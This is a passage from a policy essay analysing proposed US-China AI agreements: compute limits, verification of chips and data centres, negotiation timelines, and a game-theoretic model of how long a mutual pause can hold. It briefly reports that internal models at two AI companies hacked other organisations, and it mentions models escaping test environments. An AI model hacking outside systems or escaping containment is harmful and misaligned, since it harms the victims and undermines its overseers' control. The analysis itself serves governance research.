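The terms may also be hard for governments to accept. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that access to American research and time to catch up would attract Beijing but repel Washington. Unlike the leader in Stafford and Trager's model, Washington would be letting the laggard catch up, so it would agree only if it feared uncontrolled AI, or a dangerous concentration of power at home, more than it valued its lead. Beijing might also refuse if it expects to catch up anyway.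 The plan puts the chance that governments adopt something like it at 5 to 20 per cent.

### The draft superintelligence agreement

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The upper limit is about a quarter of the operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already public in 2025.

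Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, the 16 chips would need about two years to reach the upper limit but only a week to reach the lower one. The 16-chip threshold would therefore help enforce the ban much more than the approval requirement.

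The draft also restricts research, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no other way to make a long halt work.

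The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that runs the agreement. A small council could adjust the thresholds quickly after the agreement takes effect, much as the Montreal Protocol's members could adjust its limits, but either of two equal members could presumably block a change. The halt would last until conditions were much safer. One possible test is a record of several years in which researchers had solved problems in controlling AI.

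This is much harder law than Plan A. It has numerical limits, inspections and a dispute process, followed by sanctions and, if those fail, action to disrupt a dangerous project. Such penalties are more plausible against a small country that stays outside the agreement than against the two leaders, China and the United States. If either of them broke the agreement, the other would face a nuclear-armed rival and could threaten little more than to resume racing itself.

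Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet want such an agreement. They therefore propose starting with transparency and confidence building, and taking more demanding steps as political will increases. The pace would depend on how much leaders fear AI, as well as on how the rival has behaved.

### The conditional treaty and the framework convention

A conditional treaty would interfere less with development, at least at first. Developers of models above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

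Researchers disagree about where oversight should begin. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. The test that would trigger a pause is an even bigger problem, because small changes in a question's wording can greatly change a model's score, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. Luca Righetti notes that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may not be dangerous in practice. He wants tests that would convince policymakers that a pause is justified. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to prove that their models are safe.

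The effect of a treaty between rivals depends largely on whether auditors must prove danger or developers must prove safety. Under the first rule, each government can dispute an inconvenient result and carry on. Under the second, weak tests would make a pause the normal outcome, bringing the treaty close to the halt it was meant to avoid. The network would also need to include China, which was not among the first members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes when it launched in 2024.

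A framework convention postpones these decisions. One version, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, would let only an international laboratory develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and would ban those above an "unacceptable" level until adequate controls existed. Governments could probably agree on those terms long before they agreed on which models each term covered. The ozone convention of 1985 also began without limits, but visible damage and cheap substitutes soon helped governments agree on some. A convention on AI would be most useful if it created a scientific body and a quick way to set and tighten limits. It would also need to cover military work, which the Council of Europe's convention does not.

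### What inspectors could check

Limits on compute are popular partly because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can examine ideas. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) observes that compute is measurable and that only a few companies have enough of it for the most advanced work.

To verify a limit on training, inspectors would need to know whether declared data centres were used as their owners reported, and whether the models trained there met the rules. They would also need to rule out unreported work on known chips and hidden stocks of chips. Six largely independent sources of evidence could help, and a violator would have to defeat several of them at once. The sources are security features built into chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors that measure signals such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

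**Counting chips.** A few firms design advanced chips and a few factories make them, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory. They could find many existing ones through sales records and the power use of large data centres. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the plan's authors think governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of those authors, gives a median estimate that a competent Chinese project could secretly divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's compute. Both figures come from the plan's supporters, and nobody has tried such a search.

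Because of smuggling, China's government may not know where all the chips in the country are. Kokotajlo notes that it might then be unable to prove its good faith even if it wanted a deal. Counting also has to become more accurate as the total grows. If inspectors can tolerate missing 1 per cent of the world's compute, they can tolerate missing only 0.1 per cent once the total has grown tenfold.

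Kokotajlo argues that a small hidden project matters less than critics fear. If it could reach superintelligence in two years with so few chips, today's large companies could do so in months, and racing would be even more dangerous than the deal. This is a good argument against racing, but it is less reassuring to a state that has slowed down while its rival cheats. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal's members, or comes close enough to force them to act, at about 20 per cent.

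Satellites can show that a large data centre exists but not what its chips are doing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) divides ten methods into three groups, which need little or no access, the host's permission, or special hardware. Inspectors could use the first two groups before the special hardware is ready. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips.

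Inspectors could check how chips are used if the owner declared the work the chips had done and a sealed device recorded their network traffic. The inspectors would pick samples at random, repeat the calculations on a computer that both sides trusted and compare the results. If 1 per cent of the records were false, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. Computers could run hundreds of these checks, many more than New START's inspectors could carry out.

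Governments can't yet rely on such a system. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, and that rules on data centres could become verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the plan's technology would take one to two years to prepare. According to 80,000 Hours, the equipment would cost less than $10 billion at first and later add at most 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. The devices would have to resist tampering by a hostile government, which is harder than working in a laboratory. Training may also be difficult to distinguish from ordinary use, because some newer training methods involve running the model a great deal.

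Close monitoring may expose military work and trade secrets, the trade-off that has made other arms agreements rare. It could also expose what private citizens do. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that governments could use Plan A's monitoring equipment to read almost everything people ask an AI. The plan guarantees full privacy for only a small share of computing. One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work if a much larger share were private.

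Verifying compliance with rules on research depends mostly on human sources, since a new training method may exist only in a few researchers' heads and notes. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough to make interviews and whistleblower schemes practical. But it took 17 years for a defector to reveal the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The risk of exposure can deter cheating, but governments should not rely on human sources to reveal it in time.

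The commitments in these proposals need very different amounts of checking.

| Commitment | Checks it needs | When it could be checked |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange safety methods | None; each side judges what it receives | Now |
| Report serious AI incidents | Whistleblowers and intelligence | Now, but unreliably |
| Declare chips and data centres | Factory and sales records, satellite images, power data and visits | Largely now, with access |
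| Test models before release | Repeated tests, and proof that the tested model is the released one | Partly now; the tests themselves are weak |
| Stay below a training limit | Chip counts and checks on chip use | Roughly one to a few years after a serious start; sooner with intrusive inspections |
| Publish all frontier research | Records from research data centres, and checks that they are complete | After new equipment is in place |
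| Avoid forbidden research | Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | Never with much certainty |

### The dispute over the first step

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings Institution, 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander propose that the two governments begin with modest talks between technical experts. The experts would discuss how to test models, contain them and prevent their use in cyberattacks or weapons. The two sides would not exchange concessions. They might discuss limits later, once the talks had restored some trust.

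There are practical reasons for caution in US-China talks on AI. At the Geneva talks in 2024, the United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards trade and politics. If Washington now asked for limits, Beijing would probably bring up export controls and might suspect an attempt to hold back China's freely downloadable models. MacCarthy and Schonander point to the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, in which neither country made its commitment conditional on the other's.

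Such an exchange could help where both governments would want the same precaution anyway, for example a better way to stop a model from escaping its test environment. It would do little to encourage measures that each government avoids for fear of falling behind. Because neither side's conduct would depend on the other's, a friendly exchange would also be weak evidence that either would keep a promise that required sacrifice.

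The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published before the September talks, argued that the two countries should start discussing how to slow development of the most advanced AI. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their internal models had hacked other organisations. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had called for international efforts to control the pace. The think tank proposed an emergency line, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on pacing, open publication of safety research and a statement by the two presidents. The quoted phrase came from a post by Chinese state television, which had asked Washington to separate real dangers from ordinary competition.

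One objection is that China might use such talks to gain time or information and then break any agreement. The Center for American Progress replies that talks require only that each side see an interest in them, and that asking about a slowdown does not commit either side to one. Treasury Secretary Bessent had said on 8 September that the United States could not pause because China would not. A working group could at least find out whether that was true. Publishing safety research is a sensible early offer because, even if China published nothing in return, the United States might benefit from safer Chinese models. Some safety research also helps developers build more capable systems, so the two sides would have to agree on what to share.

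Scher and colleagues think a halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous system. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain dangerous abilities, and a limit on training will not contain a model that already has them. During a delay, more chips would also spread around the world, and governments would have time to build secret facilities. But Scher and colleagues accepted in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree, and demanding a full halt could end talks that might otherwise make both governments more worried. Their best reply is the staged version of their plan, which lets governments begin with transparency while keeping the halt as the aim.

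All three positions therefore allow talks and information sharing at the start, but they differ on whether the first meetings should openly aim at limits. Without that stated aim, the experts may exchange useful methods for years and not prepare a way to verify a limit. But stating it may lead either government to refuse to attend or to send diplomats to argue about chips.

Kokotajlo has since moved towards a fourth option, in which the United States regulates its own companies first and then asks China to match it. He tentatively suggests requiring companies to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and no more than 20 per cent for research and training. He guesses that this might slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent, and thinks it would also slow China, because Chinese developers copy many American methods. The plan resembles Osgood's unilateral first step and has the same weakness,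 which is that China could use the delay to catch up, especially if its developers depend less on American ideas than Kokotajlo believes.

Governments could start preparing for verification under any of these approaches. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that US government and industry build test sites for verification equipment and one fully verifiable data centre. Each country could also compile its own register of chips before deciding whether to show it to the other. Both measures could shorten the time between an agreement on limits and the first useful inspection, without limiting what anyone may build or requiring a concession from the rival.

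## Whether gradual steps can keep pace with AI

Governments need time to negotiate a staged agreement, and each stage has to last long enough for each side to see how the other behaves. Both delays are more harmful when the technology is changing quickly.

### Negotiating time and doubling time

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, tracks their progress by their time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks, mostly in software, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

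| Agreement | Time to reach it | Doublings at 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|
| SALT II, 1979 | 6½ years of talks | 22 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nearly 5 years from the start of the Geneva talks | 16 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 2½ years from the Vienna Convention | 8 |
| New START, 2010 | About 11 months of talks | 3 |

Projecting the trend across 22 doublings would be a mistake. But experienced negotiators based New START on an earlier treaty, and it still took long enough for AI time horizons to grow eightfold at the present rate.

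The totals also overstate how long the final bargaining took. Formal talks on the Montreal Protocol lasted about nine months. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the text of the test ban in under two weeks, working from a draft that the two Western governments had presented the year before.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent, though the horizons were much less certain. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such measures overstate what models do in real research. At an 80 per cent success rate, he puts extrapolations of METR's trend at 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal work. If that ratio stayed constant, real work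 would lag the extrapolations by five doublings, or 18 months. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown much more slowly than the extrapolations, which would lengthen the delay.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) revises the Plan A team's forecast and predicts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In Plan A, the United States and China don't reach their agreement until 2029.

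### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Time pressure remains during a pause. Gan models a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. Both stop improving their best AI systems, but their stocks of chips keep growing.

The follower normally improves through its own research and by copying what the leader has discovered. If it cheats while the leader is paused, it has less and less to copy as it gets closer, so it slows down. Let u be its progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If its own research runs at a constant speed, then

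catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u.

When u is 3.9, copying supplies about four-fifths of the follower's progress and the ratio is 2, so the follower needs 12 months to erase a six-month lead. Gan calculated the share of copying from the AI Futures Project's judgments of the lead and the catch-up time, so nobody has measured that share.

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Because four times as many chips only double the pace of research, each country's research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that starts later in the pause has more chips, so it takes less time to reach the point where the leader paused, even though the visible gap has not changed. Catching up takes 12 months if the programme starts when the pause does, 8.61 months if it starts a year later and 5.74 months if it starts two years later. If the leader can restart immediately, the catch-up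 time is also how long it has to respond.

### The price of deterrence

Suppose monitoring would uncover a secret programme at a rate of m findings per month, and let w be the response window in months. The chance of finding nothing in time is then e^(−mw). An undetected cheater gets T, and one that the other side detects in time gets R. Compliance is at least as good as cheating when

C ≥ e^(−mw)T + (1 − e^(−mw))R.

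Rearranging gives the least monitoring that deters:

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]/w = ln(2.2/1.5)/w ≈ 0.383/w.

The chance of detection needed to deter a cheater is still 32 per cent, as in the simpler calculation, which leaves out time. But monitoring has to reach that level in less and less time.

Monitoring also costs money. Let η be each country's cost for one unit of m. A country will join only if C − ηm is at least R, the payoff from racing, so the most monitoring it will pay for is

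m ≤ (C − R)/η.

Gan sets η at 27, which gives a limit of 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 findings per month. The two conditions meet when w is 0.383 × 27/1.5, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
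| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Inspectors could still deter cheating in month 24, but monitoring would cost so much that both countries would prefer to race, which pays 1.0.

A pause that fails this early loses part of its benefit. In Gan's simulations, a race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. A mutual pause with continued safety research lowers the risk to 27 per cent if it lasts a year, 7 per cent if it lasts two and 2.3 per cent if it lasts three. These figures assume that the first country to finish the race also ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the risk after a two-year pause is still 79 per cent.

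### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Copying supplies 41% of the follower's progress instead of 81% | 2.5 |
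| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never |

Each month that a government needs to restart its programme shortens the workable pause by about four months. Cheaper monitoring lengthens it substantially. Even if the cost of monitoring fell by only a sixth over two years, the countries could still afford what they need in month 24.

Matched safety research makes cooperation more valuable. Gan assumes that the follower would otherwise do less of it than the leader. If the agreement commits the follower to the same amount, the risk during the pause falls and C rises from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to cheat and will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

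Rivals with similar amounts of compute have less time to respond. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind needs only 4.4 months to catch up, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The two countries could not start a pause at the assumed cost, but they could at half that cost, because a window of 3.45 months would then be enough.

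The size of the lead matters just as much. The Asia Society estimates that China is only two to three months behind the United States. If copying accounted for the same share of China's progress as in Gan's example, the simple formula gives a catch-up time of four to six months, which is also too short for a pause unless monitoring becomes cheaper.

A wider American lead would lengthen the response window but make the terms harder for China to accept. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to slow down if that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to encourage a mutual deal by threatening to throttle trade. If China's share of control after a race would be 45 per cent instead of 50, its gain from cooperating would be smaller, and Gan's date would move from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

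### How much weight the date can bear

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the date of 18.9 months is not a forecast for any treaty. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, because it requires only that a secret programme benefit from the growing stock of chips. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout, as it does in the simple repeated game.

The model treats the resources spent on monitoring as its only downside. It leaves out the risk that inspectors might learn secrets, which is central to Coe and Vaynman's account. Including that risk would bring the date forward and might rule out a pause altogether. Gan also assumes every finding is true, although real inspectors would raise false alarms.

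Another assumption is that being overtaken during the pause is itself a serious loss. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still finishes the race first after the scheduled restart. The clock therefore applies to this follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance because it allows a crippling cyberattack.

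With the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time. To keep that success rate to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, the parties would need more than three times as much monitoring as they are willing to pay for.

Greater danger can make an agreement harder to keep. The payoffs in the game imply a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe from a race, half the 80 per cent used in the simulation. If governments believed the higher figure, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than restart the race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous. With these risks, cooperation can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

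### Designing stages against a clock

The slow tests of good faith in Hua and Watson's model do not fit easily into this timetable. In the example with a discount factor of 0.5, reaching the full stake took about 16 increases, or four years if each stage lasted three months.

Shorter stages would reveal less about whether a rival is cheating. With the least monitoring that deters cheating at the start of Gan's pause, inspectors would need 31 months on average to find a secret programme, and would have only a 9 per cent chance of finding one during a three-month stage. A government that moved to the next stage because the last one had gone well would be relying on very little evidence. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, the parties would need about 14 times as much monitoring as they would pay for in the example. Gradual steps can still limit what a government loses if its rival cheats,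 but they are a poor way to learn whether it is cheating when that takes years to detect.

Governments can prepare some steps before anyone agrees to a pause. The test sites and chip registers that IFP recommends should make monitoring cheaper. To respond faster, governments can also decide who would judge a suspicious finding, and keep plans and staff ready to restart a paused programme. If they wait until the pause has begun, they will be doing this work while the time available to respond is already shrinking.

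The model implies that inspections must become stricter over time, although people usually expect them to relax as trust grows. By month 18, the parties need 69 per cent more monitoring than at the start to deter the same rival. A rule that inspectors must find any secret programme within a year is adequate on the first day. After a year of compliance, however, a secret programme could catch up in 8.61 months, so inspectors who found it after ten months would satisfy the rule but be too late. A treaty could avoid this by setting stricter detection standards for later stages before either side could treat a request for more inspections as an accusation.

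In Gan's model, growth in compute shrinks the response window, so the window would stop shrinking if neither country could add chips. But such a limit would be expensive, because customers as well as laboratories use the growing supply of compute, and secret improvements in training methods could still shorten the window.

A scheduled end to a pause can help when it comes before a secret programme could catch up. In Gan's three-year pause, this is true from month 31.8 onwards. The dangerous period is between months 18.9 and 31.8, because monitoring has become too expensive and the restart is still far enough away for cheating to work. An 18-month pause would end before that period. This differs from the usual problem of a known last round because a cheater here needs months to benefit from its advance. It might still cheat near the end to get a head start on the next race, but Gan does not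 calculate the value of that head start.

If the parties renewed an 18-month pause, the second pause would begin with a window of about seven months, down from the original 12. They would need cheaper monitoring or better terms to keep it going.

### Small steps now, or limits before trust

Many analysts think the United States and China will accept only modest steps for now. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States can gain from cooperating with China on AI safety without trusting it or slowing down. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, recommends starting with emergency contact points between government agencies, which could later grow into a fuller system for handling crises. Xiao adds that governments have the authority to act but companies and universities have most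 of the knowledge about frontier risks. This also affects response time, since officials who cannot interpret a warning will be slow to respond to it.

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht doubts that governments will agree on preventive institutions at all. He argues that the United States wants little from other countries on AI regulation, and that both great powers guard their models too closely to accept inspection. Governments also change their views of AI faster than they can negotiate. The European Union's AI Act, for example, began as a technical consumer law, but when AI became politically important, leaders reopened earlier compromises and the act almost failed. A staged agreement has the same weakness, because a bargain about cyberattacks may look irrelevant to leaders who now worry about jobs.

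Leicht instead expects leaders to make narrow deals in a hurry after a shock. He advises researchers to keep short, separable proposals "in the drawer" for that moment. American and Chinese diplomacy in 2026 produced talks but no limits, which fits his view fairly well. The test ban talks also support his advice, since negotiators who already had a draft finished them quickly.

His historical examples are less reassuring about AI. The naval powers signed the Washington treaty in 1922, more than three years after the First World War ended, and the 2015 Iran deal dealt with a danger that governments had understood for decades. Both problems were still manageable when governments acted. Waiting for a shock works only if the shock is survivable and leaves enough time to respond. By September 2026, Leicht and Singer (2026) were warning in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that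 most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI.

Other writers think waiting for trust would waste the opportunity. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not depend on trust. China Focus argues that governments should act while about two dozen laboratories, most with close ties to the state, do the most advanced work. The essay warns that commercial networks and freely downloadable models will soon make rules harder to enforce. This is a good reason to hurry with rules on who may use powerful models, but a weaker one to hurry with limits on training, because selling access to a model abroad does not give the buyers the chips to train a better one.

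Gan's model supports Wagman on trust, since neither country trusts the other and each complies because it would not gain by cheating. But the model requires effective monitoring and a credible ability to restart, and a pact announced before either exists would be little more than a promise. The modest steps are therefore most valuable when they build those two things. An agreed definition of an incident or a tested inspection device does that, while another general discussion of AI risk probably does not.

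Time may be too short even for that preparation. Plan A's supporters estimate its verification technology would take one to two years to get ready, so work started now would finish between late 2027 and late 2028. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, a first limit on training would have to rely on cruder checks, such as inspectors stationed inside data centres. Governments could arrange these checks sooner, but the checks would expose more of the secrets that Gan's calculation leaves out.
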